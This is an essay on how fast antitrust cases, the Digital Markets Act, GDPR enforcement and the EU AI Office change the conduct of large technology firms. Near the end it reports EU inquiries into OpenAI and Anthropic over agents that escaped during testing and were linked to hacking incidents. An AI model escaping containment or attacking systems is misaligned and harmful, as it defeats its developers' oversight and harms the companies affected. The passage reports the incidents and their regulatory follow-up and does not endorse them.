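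The second reason is weaker than it looks. As Montoya points out in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (2026), potential buyers did testify, but they could not commit to a purchase before examining the business. The government also presented evidence that Google had replaced one unfair tactic with another and had violated remedies abroad, which is a good reason not to presume it will comply. A judge has since postponed the first trial in the private lawsuits, over a suit by the publishers Gannett and the Daily Mail, from April to October 2027.

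The time advantage of behavioural remedies also depends on terms that the Justice Department and Google are still disputing. In early October they filed rival versions of the final judgment. The department wants Google to connect AdX to Prebid within six months, and Google wants twelve. Google also wants up to 24 months to make the changes outside the United States, longer than the 15 months in Brinkema's comparison. The two sides also disagree about who should nominate the compliance monitor.

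In mid-November Brinkema had still not entered a final judgment, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* of that week. The remedies take effect 60 days after she enters it and last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted. Google plans to appeal.

### Do the remedies open the markets?

Supporters say behavioural remedies let rivals in without damaging products that people rely on. AdX handles 55 million requests per second by Google's estimate, and more than 90% of DFP's publisher customers pay nothing for DFP. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ad tech ruling "a significant victory" even though the court did not order a sale. It credited its trial team with getting Google's executives to offer further concessions while testifying. The department has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is plausible that Google offered more because a breakup was still possible. If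 so, asking for a breakup can be worthwhile even when the court refuses.

Critics say the remedies leave both monopolies in place. Two judges found that Google had broken the law and then let it keep its "dangerous competitive weapons", as Vaheesan puts it in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government. Montoya considers the ad tech duties a good first step, but points out that both sides had already accepted most of them. She estimates that the duties will have about five years to end the monopoly once enforcement is running.

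The Search ruling does not seem to have frightened investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 45% in value between that ruling and the ad tech ruling a year later, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). But this is weak evidence that the Search remedies are ineffective, because enthusiasm for AI also raised Alphabet's share price. It fell about 12.6% in one day in October 2026, when investors saw how little Google's AI search was earning.

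Market shares may not be a reliable measure of the order's effect either, because Google could lose share in 2028 for largely unrelated reasons. Its ad tech revenue was already falling before the remedies began. The Trade Desk, a large independent competitor that serves advertisers, also reported a slight fall in quarterly sales in November, amid growing competition from Amazon.

If Judge Brinkema gives Google extra time to comply abroad, its duties would at first apply only in the United States. Researchers could then compare similar publishers inside and outside the country, which might help show what the duties achieve. Research would be an unfortunate reason to make foreign publishers wait, but the comparison would provide better evidence than most antitrust remedies do.

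### Meta and the market at trial

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and wanted Meta to sell both. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The law the FTC sued under required it to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, not just in 2014 or 2020.

The outcome therefore depended on which companies counted as Meta's competitors in 2025. The FTC said Meta dominated the market for "personal social networking" apps, which people use to keep up with friends and family, and that its main rival there was Snapchat. Judge Boasberg decided that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market. When TikTok was unavailable, people spent more time on Facebook and Instagram, which suggests they treated the apps as substitutes. With TikTok included, Meta's market share was too small for a monopoly.

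Meta's figures make the FTC's market definition look rather outdated. Friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). However, Meta designs those feeds, and a firm that can change its product during a five-year lawsuit can also change the market in which a court will judge it. Meta probably promoted short videos because TikTok was taking its users, not to influence the lawsuit, but the effect on the FTC's case was the same.

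The ruling left open whether the purchases were harmful. Meta may have bought a dangerous rival in 2012, enjoyed a monopoly for years and lost it to TikTok before the trial. If so, the public suffered harm and got no remedy. The FTC has appealed, with support from more than two dozen state attorneys general, and the appeals court will hear this case in January 2027 as well.

Two other US monopolisation cases were still awaiting trial in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*: the FTC's case against Amazon, filed in September 2023, and the Justice Department's case against Apple, filed in March 2024.

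### Google Shopping and the length of cases

European enforcement has been slower still. In November 2010 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google favoured its own price-comparison service in search results. It spent several years trying to negotiate a settlement, then ruled against Google in June 2017 and fined it €2.42 billion. The Commission found that Google showed its own service at the top of the page while its ranking system pushed competing services far down. The EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began.

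From September 2017, before the appeals were decided, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the shopping box on its results page. Many rivals complained that bidding forced them to give Google much of their profit. Foundem, the small British website whose complaint had helped start the case, had closed in 2016.

A second European case shows that litigation can continue for years after a decision and a fine. In 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over contracts that restricted rival search ads on other websites between 2006 and 2016. A court annulled the fine in 2024. On 12 November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended overturning that judgment and sending the case back for reconsideration.

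The table compares these cases with the older ones. It counts years from the filing of the lawsuit or, for Google Shopping, from the opening of the investigation.

| Case | Start | Years to liability | Years to remedy | Years to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T patents | January 1949 | Settled | 7.0 | About 6, as firms began to use the patents before the decree |
| IBM | January 1969 | Dropped after 13.0 | None | 0.4 to separate software prices, though the cause is disputed |
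| AT&T breakup | November 1974 | Settled | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | 1.9 | 4.5 | No rival to Windows when the decree ended after 13.0 |
| Google Shopping | November 2010 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 to a new results page; 13.8 to the end of appeals |
| Google Search | October 2020 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 to the exclusivity ban; data sharing still not ready after 6.0 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won after 4.9 | None | None |
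| Google ad tech | January 2023 | 2.2 | 3.6 | None after 3.8 |

Faster trials would solve only part of the problem. The ad tech case reached a liability ruling in little more than two years, but a year and a half later publishers are still waiting for any change that the court can enforce. In the Search case, ChatGPT appeared two years after the complaint, and by the remedies stage it had changed what both sides were arguing about. In a monopolisation case against an AI developer, the technology would change the dispute sooner, because developers release new models so often.

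### Was merger review too late, and is it too late for AI?

The FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase before it went through and closed its investigation in 2012 without taking action. It also let the WhatsApp purchase proceed in 2014. People often conclude from these deals that regulators must review such purchases earlier, but the hard part was prediction, because Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue, and nobody could be sure what it would become as an independent company.

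Approving an acquisition can also make it harder to undo later. Google got the business that became DFP by buying DoubleClick in 2008, with regulators' approval. In 2026, Brinkema treated approved acquisitions as one of the lawful reasons for Google's strength, which counted against a breakup.

Regulators began to examine the large investments in AI developers while the market was still young. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by then or soon after, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. All three investors also sell cloud computing, which AI developers need in large quantities.

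The FTC published a staff report on the partnerships a year later, in January 2025. It found that the investors had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and sometimes consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff saw three risks: other developers might struggle to get computing power and engineers, the partnered developers might find it expensive to switch cloud providers, and the investors might learn sensitive information about companies they also compete with. The staff did not accuse anybody of breaking the law, and the report did not require any change to the contracts.

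Britain's competition authority went further and asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers. It decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's or Google's investment in Anthropic under its merger rules. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had not gained control. The authority thought that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of it. So timing mattered a little, but the larger obstacle was that merger law requires a change of control, and an investor can get much of what it wants through contracts alone.

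Some of the feared harm has eased without an order. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% but lost its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI has since bought capacity from Amazon too. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could provide, although regulators' attention may have made Microsoft more willing to give up that right.

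Unlike Instagram, OpenAI and Anthropic still have their own managers, products and customers, so selling an investor's shares would be far simpler than separating Instagram from Meta after more than a decade. But the sale would leave in place the cloud contracts and any rights to use the developer's models. If those cause the harm, the useful remedy would be to limit exclusive terms, preferably before the developer has built its systems around one supplier.

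In the Search case, the Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. After Anthropic objected that it would lose an important source of money, the department asked in March 2025 only for advance notice of future AI investments. Judge Mehta refused this request because it was unrelated to Google's illegal conduct, according to the extract from his opinion in Picker's *Antitrust* (2025). The case was about default search contracts, so a general duty to report AI investments would have to come from legislation or the merger-notification rules.

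## Did rules set in advance work better than court cases?

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, two months after the US Justice Department sued Google over search. The Act's duties took effect in March 2024, almost two years before most of the judgment in that case did. Rules set in advance were faster, at least where the required change was easy to describe. They worked less well when a firm wanted to resist. There is still little evidence of how much users have gained.

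### How the Digital Markets Act works

An antitrust trial is largely about how to define the market and whether the firm's conduct harmed competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids both questions by presuming that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller company after an investigation, and a company above the thresholds can argue that its service is not an important gateway. Google and Microsoft succeeded with this argument for their email services because email runs on open standards.

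By April 2026, seven gatekeepers had 23 designated services between them, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

A gatekeeper has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties. For example, it must let people remove most pre-installed apps, open its operating system to rival app stores and devices, and ask for consent before combining personal data from different services. It may not rank its own services above competitors' similar services. Every year the gatekeeper publishes a compliance report and answers questions about it at a public workshop. If a duty is too vague to apply, the Commission can open "specification" proceedings to spell out what the firm must do. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

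Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned takeovers of digital companies, including those too small for merger review. They had reported 55 by the end of 2025, and the vast majority of those reported that year involved AI. The Commission would now at least learn of a deal like Facebook's purchase of Instagram. But the duty, like merger review, would probably not cover a minority investment such as Microsoft's in OpenAI.

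### Speed

Gatekeepers were quickest to make changes they could make by dropping a contract term or adding a screen. Apple allowed other app stores on the iPhone for the first time, and Apple and Google began showing users a list of browsers or search engines to choose from.

The Commission claims that competition cases would have taken much longer to achieve the same results as the Act, but it has not measured this. The US Search case supports the claim, although the comparison overstates the Act's advantage. The Act's rules draw heavily on EU competition law, where years of earlier cases had already shown what to ban.

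For harder duties, rules set in advance lose almost all of this advantage over court cases. Since March 2024 Google has had to offer rival search engines data on what people search for and click on. It offered a dataset, but there was "no meaningful uptake", according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which sets out the evidence behind the review. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must provide. If rivals start licensing the data in January 2027 as planned, they will have waited almost three years since the duty took effect.

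Enforcement of the ban on favouring one's own services has been even slower. The Commission began investigating Google for this under antitrust law in 2010 and opened a new investigation under the Act in March 2024. A year later it told Google that it had provisionally found a breach, but it had not reached a final decision by April 2026.

### Compliance

By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into suspected breaches. Four were still open, and it had closed one without a finding after Apple made it easier to change browsers and other defaults. The other two led to decisions against Apple and Meta in April 2025.

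The Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million, according to the news site AlgeriaTech, for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between having their data combined for advertising and paying for a subscription. Both companies appealed but also changed their terms. Since January 2026, Meta has offered Europeans a free version with less personalised ads.

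Apple also appealed against two specification decisions from March 2025. One requires it to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. Despite its appeal, Apple had opened several of them by December. The Act has not ended litigation, but its duties apply during appeals, whereas Google's duties in the US ad tech case have yet to begin.

A gatekeeper can also obey a rule in a way that makes the rule nearly useless. Epic Games, which runs a rival app store, reported that 65% of people who tried to install its store on an iPhone gave up partway. The figure fell to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025, three months after the Commission provisionally found Apple's terms for rival stores unlawful. Epic has fought Apple in court for years and wants regulators to keep up the pressure, but such a large drop right after the redesign suggests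 that the old process was putting people off.

Other duties have had little practical effect. Apple and Google no longer require app developers to use their payment systems, but several developers who want to switch say that other terms still prevent them. By March 2026, Google had received 57 public requests to open Android features to other companies and had released nothing in response. Apple released solutions for 22 of the more than 100 requests it had received. Some of the unmet requests may have been unreasonable, so these numbers alone do not prove a breach.

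### Effects for users

After the browser choice screens appeared, Aloha reported a 250% surge in new users and Opera a 164% rise in new EU users on iPhones. Firefox said its daily iPhone users had doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a small browser can grow by 250% and still have few users. The Commission does not compare EU users with iPhone owners elsewhere, who did not get the screens.

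At least five rival app stores have opened on the iPhone, though public data on their use is hard to find. Two new messaging apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, have been able to exchange messages with WhatsApp since November 2025. It is too early to know whether many people want rival app stores or messaging between apps.

The consent screens provide the best evidence of an effect on users. More than 45% of users at some gatekeepers refused to let the company combine their data, and up to 90% refused on some screens. These users got something they wanted immediately, without waiting for a new competitor to appear. But the refusal rate depends on how the gatekeeper designs the screen, so the regulator has to keep checking the screens.

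Some businesses lost out when Google changed its results page to give more room to comparison sites. A trade association said that some retailers had lost 40–50% of their unpaid search traffic, and small hotels reported falls of 20–30% in web traffic or direct sales. Trade associations have a reason to pick the worst cases, but the complaint is plausible because a hotel that loses visibility to a booking site has to pay commission to get the same guest. One of the largest booking sites also belongs to a gatekeeper.

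The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, acknowledges that services may work together less smoothly under the Digital Markets Act. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Act's interoperability duties. It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from legal uncertainty and how much from Apple's wish to see the Act weakened.

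### What the Act does about AI and cloud services

The European Commission decided in April 2026 not to amend the Digital Markets Act, although many respondents to its review had asked for the Act to cover AI and cloud computing better. The Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing duties (Kirkwood 2026, *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*).

Cloud computing is on the Act's list of services, but no provider met the thresholds in 2023. The thresholds count users in a way that suits an app store better than a company renting out servers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services anyway. It aimed to finish within 12 months, and a designated firm would then have six months to comply. On that timetable, the duties would start around May 2027, more than three years after the first gatekeepers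 had to comply.

Chatbots are not on the list as a category, but the Commission may designate some of them as "virtual assistants", which are on it. The Act also covers AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service, such as the AI summaries in Google Search. The Commission has also opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has.

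When Meta banned AI providers from offering their chatbots through WhatsApp, the Commission opened an antitrust case in December 2025. In February 2026, it warned Meta that it might order a temporary reversal of the ban before reaching a final decision. A fixed list of rules is fast only for conduct its drafters foresaw. For other conduct, a regulator that can impose interim measures may be faster.

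### What happened when US phone companies had to share their networks

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was an earlier attempt to open markets with rules set in advance. The 1984 breakup had left the Baby Bells with local monopolies, because few rivals could afford to run a new wire to every house. Congress let competitors lease parts of the Bells' networks at low regulated prices. It also required phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers.

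Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025), in *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, consider the leasing rules a failure. Both worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, while it was trying to apply them. The FCC issued broad leasing rules in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and courts repeatedly found that it had not justified their costs. Leasing also gave both sides less reason to invest, because the Bells would have had to share what they built and their competitors could profit by reselling the Bells' service without building anything.

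Mobile and cable companies with their own networks eventually provided the competition. Nearly every US household had a landline in 1996, but only about a quarter do today.

That decline does not prove that leasing was useless. Mobile phones would have replaced many landlines anyway, and leasing may have lowered some people's bills in the meantime. Nuechterlein and Shelanski do not compare prices in places with more and less leasing. They argue more convincingly that the regulator spent a decade on a market that was about to shrink.

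They think other advance rules worked well. Long-distance carriers such as MCI could compete with AT&T only because regulators made the Bell System connect their calls. The rule letting customers keep their phone numbers made it much easier to switch companies, including from a landline to a mobile phone, and required only a modest network upgrade. Both rules helped firms that had built something of their own.

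For AI, the closest equivalent to keeping one's phone number would be a right to move chat histories and saved preferences to another chatbot. A duty to connect chatbots seems less useful, since anyone can use several at once. The FCC dropped a similar duty for AOL's instant messaging service in 2003 for that reason. A duty to lease out a leading model would be closest to the network-sharing rules and would raise the same question about who will pay for the next model.

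### How the Do-Not-Call rule survived

In 2003 the FTC created a national list of phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. In *Regulating Big Tech*, Kovacic and Hyman (2022) describe how close the list came to failing. Both worked for the FTC at the time, Kovacic as its general counsel, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

The FTC's first problem was its legal authority. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, but an unwanted sales call is usually neither, so the law was a poor fit. The agency relied instead on a 1994 telemarketing law that let it ban "abusive" calls. It also required people to sign up for the do-not-call list themselves, because the Supreme Court had upheld a similar system for unwanted mail in 1970. Blocking sales calls to everyone by default would have protected more people but would have been easier to challenge as a restriction on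 free speech.

Two federal courts ruled against the FTC anyway. One objection was that Congress had not authorised the fees that paid for the list, and Congress fixed that in three days. By luck, the FTC's appeal went to three judges who were friendlier to regulation than most of their colleagues. They let the list go ahead and later upheld it.

The practical preparation was just as important. The FTC has no power over phone companies, banks or charities, so it persuaded the FCC to adopt a matching rule. The FTC hired AT&T to run the list and tested the system in advance, but so many people signed up in the first hour that it still nearly crashed. The FTC also left stricter state laws in force, the approach Trahan's November outline takes to state AI laws.

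Unwanted calls fell sharply, then came back when cheap software let callers dial automatically and fake their numbers. The FTC was slow to respond. A rule for AI developers would probably go out of date faster, and the public would find this harder to notice than a return of unwanted calls. A safety rule against rare disasters may look successful for years only because none has happened yet.

The legal lesson applies most directly to the FTC's proposed statement on preempting state AI laws. An agency whose authority is already in dispute should not count on getting a favorable panel of judges, or on Congress intervening within three days to help it.

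### Should AI suppliers have the duties of a utility?

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, in their 2024 article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose advance rules for the whole AI supply chain, which they divide into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate some of these layers, and several operate in more than one. A cloud company that also develops models has a reason to give competing developers worse terms. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate some of these businesses and require others to serve all customers on equal terms, as the law has long required of railways and phone companies.

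In 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a framework based on charters. A bank needs a charter before it can open and can lose it for breaking the conditions, which gives a regulator power without a lawsuit. However, few people would believe a threat to close a company with hundreds of millions of users, so a charter would need milder penalties too.

Alden Abbott and Satya Marar reply that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement is enough. The telephone leasing rules support their view, because regulators misjudged where competition would come from, and AI is changing faster than telephones were. But the Google cases show that a harmed competitor may have to wait a long time, and an AI start-up that loses access to computing power could be out of business before the trial begins.

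A ban on discriminating between customers seems easier to justify than separation. It resembles the rule that made AT&T connect MCI's calls, and it leaves investors free to fund AI developers. It would need a safety exception so that developers could refuse customers who wanted help with a cyberattack. The regulator would then have to check that developers did not use the exception to shut out competitors. Apple already cites security, sometimes correctly, to defend some of its limits on other companies' access to the iPhone.

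### Detailed rules or general principles?

Safety rules raise a separate problem, because nobody yet knows exactly what a developer should have to do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues discuss this problem in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require a developer to keep its models safe, while a rule might require it to run a particular test for dangerous capabilities before release. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles can adapt to new technology, but companies and regulators will argue about what they mean.

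The paper recommends starting with principles, supervising developers closely and quickly building the regulator's expertise. It then recommends making the requirements more specific as people learn which safety measures work. California's SB 53 roughly follows the first step, since each developer writes its own safety framework.

The Digital Markets Act shows why supervision matters. Its requirement of "effective" interoperability was close to a principle, and Apple made much faster progress on it after the Commission named nine features. The Commission could write that list because rival device makers told it what they needed. An AI regulator has no equivalent group to ask whether a model is safe, so it will depend more on its own engineers. If it cannot hire them, developers will decide for themselves what their safety frameworks mean.

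## How well was European data-protection law enforced, and did its fines deter?

The GDPR left enforcement to national authorities, which for most of the large US technology firms meant Ireland's, whereas the European Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act itself. By the end of 2025 Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million. Most of the rest is under appeal, so firms may still have to pay it. But a fine is a weak deterrent when it comes years after the violation and payment is delayed for years more. Orders to stop or change a practice have often worked faster, though courts can suspend those too.

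### What the GDPR requires of a firm

A firm may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. Commercial services mostly rely on three: the person's consent, a contract that the firm could not perform without the data, or the firm's "legitimate interests" where these outweigh the person's. The firm must also explain what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and protect what it keeps. People can ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected or deleted, and object to some uses. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects. A firm that sends data outside the EU must generally ensure that the data stays about as well protected there.

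The choice of legal ground can be worth a lot of money. If a social network needs consent for personalised advertising, people can refuse and keep using the network, but if it can treat the advertising as part of its contract with them, they have to accept it or leave.

### How a cross-border case works

An Austrian who thinks that Facebook has broken the GDPR can complain to the Austrian authority, but that authority usually cannot decide the case. The lead authority does, and for Facebook's owner, Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. This "one-stop shop" spares a firm from dealing with 27 separate regulators. A disputed case goes through five steps:

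1. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
2. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.
4. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.
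5. The firm can appeal in the lead authority's national courts.

Most complaints end before a decision. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 163 were resolved amicably and only six led to a decision.

The dispute over Meta's advertising shows how long the full enforcement process can take. Just before the GDPR took effect, Meta rewrote its terms of service so that it could rely on a contract with its users, instead of their consent, to use their data for advertising.

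| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR takes effect. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, files complaints about the new terms the same day |
| October 2021 | The DPC's draft decision on Facebook accepts the contract argument. It proposes a fine of €28–36 million for not informing users clearly |
| 5 December 2022 | After other authorities object, the Board rejects the contract argument |
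| January 2023 | The DPC announces fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram |
| April 2023 | Meta switches to "legitimate interests" as its legal ground |
| November 2023 | After the Board rejects that ground too, Meta asks users to consent or pay for a subscription |
| January 2025 | The DPC loses a lawsuit against the Board, which had told it to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data as well |

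The fines came about 55 months after the complaints, and Ireland took some 40 of those months to produce a draft. The other authorities then objected that accepting Meta's argument would reduce the GDPR to a "pro forma instrument" (Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*). Their objections added 14 months but also raised the Facebook fine about sixfold.

Noyb also filed a complaint about forced consent against Google on the same day. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so France could act without anyone else's agreement. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. The cases were not identical, but the large difference in speed suggests that much of the delay in Meta's case came from Ireland and the one-stop shop.

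Another case against Meta has taken even longer. In 2018 someone asked the company for a copy of data that its download tools did not provide. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court two months later.

The EU adopted a separate regulation on GDPR procedure in November 2025, which will apply from April 2027. It gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It also makes the lead authority share its view of the main issues early, so that disagreements emerge before it has spent years on a draft. The Facebook draft would have arrived at least a year sooner under these deadlines. But the regulation sets no deadline for the courts, where most of the fines are now.

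### Have companies paid only 1% of their fines?

These are some of the largest fines under the GDPR:

| Company | Authority and date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, July 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising without a valid legal ground |
| TikTok | Ireland, April 2025 | €530 million | Giving staff in China access to European users' data |
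| Meta | Ireland, September 2022 | €405 million | Exposing children's data on Instagram |
| Meta | Ireland, January 2023 | €390 million | Personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram |

In TechRadar's *GDPR fines are almost never paid, will the AI Act be different?*, the privacy specialist Valerie Lyons argues that the fines do not work, citing the fact that companies have paid only 1% of those imposed in Ireland. Critics often apply that figure to GDPR fines in general, but it doesn't cover countries such as France and Luxembourg, which have their own rules on appeals and collection.

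For Ireland, 1% is too high. *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026) reports that companies had paid €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines, or about 0.5%, based on figures the DPC released under freedom-of-information law. Of that €20 million, €17 million came from fines imposed in 2022. This was probably a single payment, since the DPC fined Meta exactly that amount in March 2022.

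However, Irish law does not let the DPC collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and most of the money is under appeal, so a fine can be unpaid without the company refusing to pay. The DPC told Foxe that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. If the companies lose their appeals, the share paid could rise from under 1% to well over half within a few years.

The appeals are slow partly because the law is still unsettled. Many of the fines depend on WhatsApp's challenge in the EU courts to a decision of the Board, and Irish judges were still working out in 2025 what kind of appeal a fined company is entitled to. Companies also have a reason to let an appeal drag on. At Meta's request, the High Court in Dublin put one of the company's appeals on hold until the EU courts had decided the WhatsApp case. The Court of Appeal reversed this in May 2025, partly because the pause would have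 hindered the DPC's work.

Court challenges can also delay orders. The DPC told TikTok to make its data transfers to China comply with the GDPR within six months or stop them. TikTok argued that complying would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, and in November 2025 the High Court suspended the order until TikTok's appeal was decided. According to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, the court later asked the DPC to reassess the order.

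TikTok had also told the DPC that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025, near the end of the investigation, TikTok admitted that some had been stored there. The DPC had to open a second investigation, which included an inspection of TikTok's offices. Its first decision had relied on what TikTok knew, or claimed to know, about its own systems.

Smaller organisations have been easier to deal with. In November 2024 the DPC fined Sligo County Council €29,500 and restricted its use of surveillance cameras. Inspectors visited the sites the following June, and by September the DPC was satisfied that the council had fixed the problems.

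### GDPR cases against AI developers

The GDPR is hard to apply to AI training. A developer that collects text from the web has no contract with the people mentioned in it and no practical way to ask them all for consent. Developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, and regulators have to decide whether those interests outweigh people's privacy.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service at the end of April with several changes (Chiara, 2025). Users could now keep their conversations out of training, and people could object to OpenAI using their data to train its models. The order very probably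 caused these changes, since OpenAI made them to get the service back online.

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, and for failing to inform users properly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

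The court annulled the fine because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, which the court held made Ireland the lead authority. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court relied on a European Data Protection Board opinion, under which a company that sets up its main European office during a case can benefit from the one-stop shop from then on. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, but an article for the Cross-Border Data Forum describes the violations themselves as "difficult to contest on the merits".

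Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, think the court got this wrong. The Garante had fined OpenAI only for violations it considered finished, and had already passed the one it considered ongoing to the Irish regulator. Christakis and Monga doubt that the Irish regulator could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office in Ireland, which might leave nobody able to do so.

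The same problem could arise with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. It has no establishment in the EU. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all the other countries' cases by opening an office in one EU country shortly before the fines were due. Other courts may well disagree, and the EU's highest court has not ruled on the question.

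Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has got quick results by stepping in before or during training. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to. Meta went ahead only in 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the DPC asked the High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its Grok models on European users' posts, and within days X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed data. By contrast, the DPC opened a full investigation of Grok's training data in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of that year.

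Early intervention matters more for AI than for advertising, because it is hard to remove one person's data from a model after training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that authorities could in some cases order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. Deletion would probably hurt a developer far more than a €15 million fine, but it would also affect every customer who depended on the model, so a regulator may be reluctant to order it.

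### Why the AI Act relies on a central office

The AI Act leaves most AI systems to national authorities but gives general-purpose models to the Commission's AI Office. This avoids the wait for a lead authority and the dispute over jurisdiction that saved OpenAI from the Italian fine. The Office also supervises products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

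According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can first demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the tests and the fining procedure work.

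The Office's August requests for information required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor use of their models. More than 30 other companies, which had not published detailed summaries of their training data, had to provide those summaries and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over their escaped agents are the more serious test. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter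 sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. The exemption also seems weaker for any model that was already on the market when the developer tested it.

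The Office has started faster than Ireland did, but a request for information comes well before a decision. The Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces centrally, is a better guide to the likely pace. The Commission opened its first formal case under that Act, against X, in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. That is less than half the time Ireland took to decide its case on Meta's advertising.

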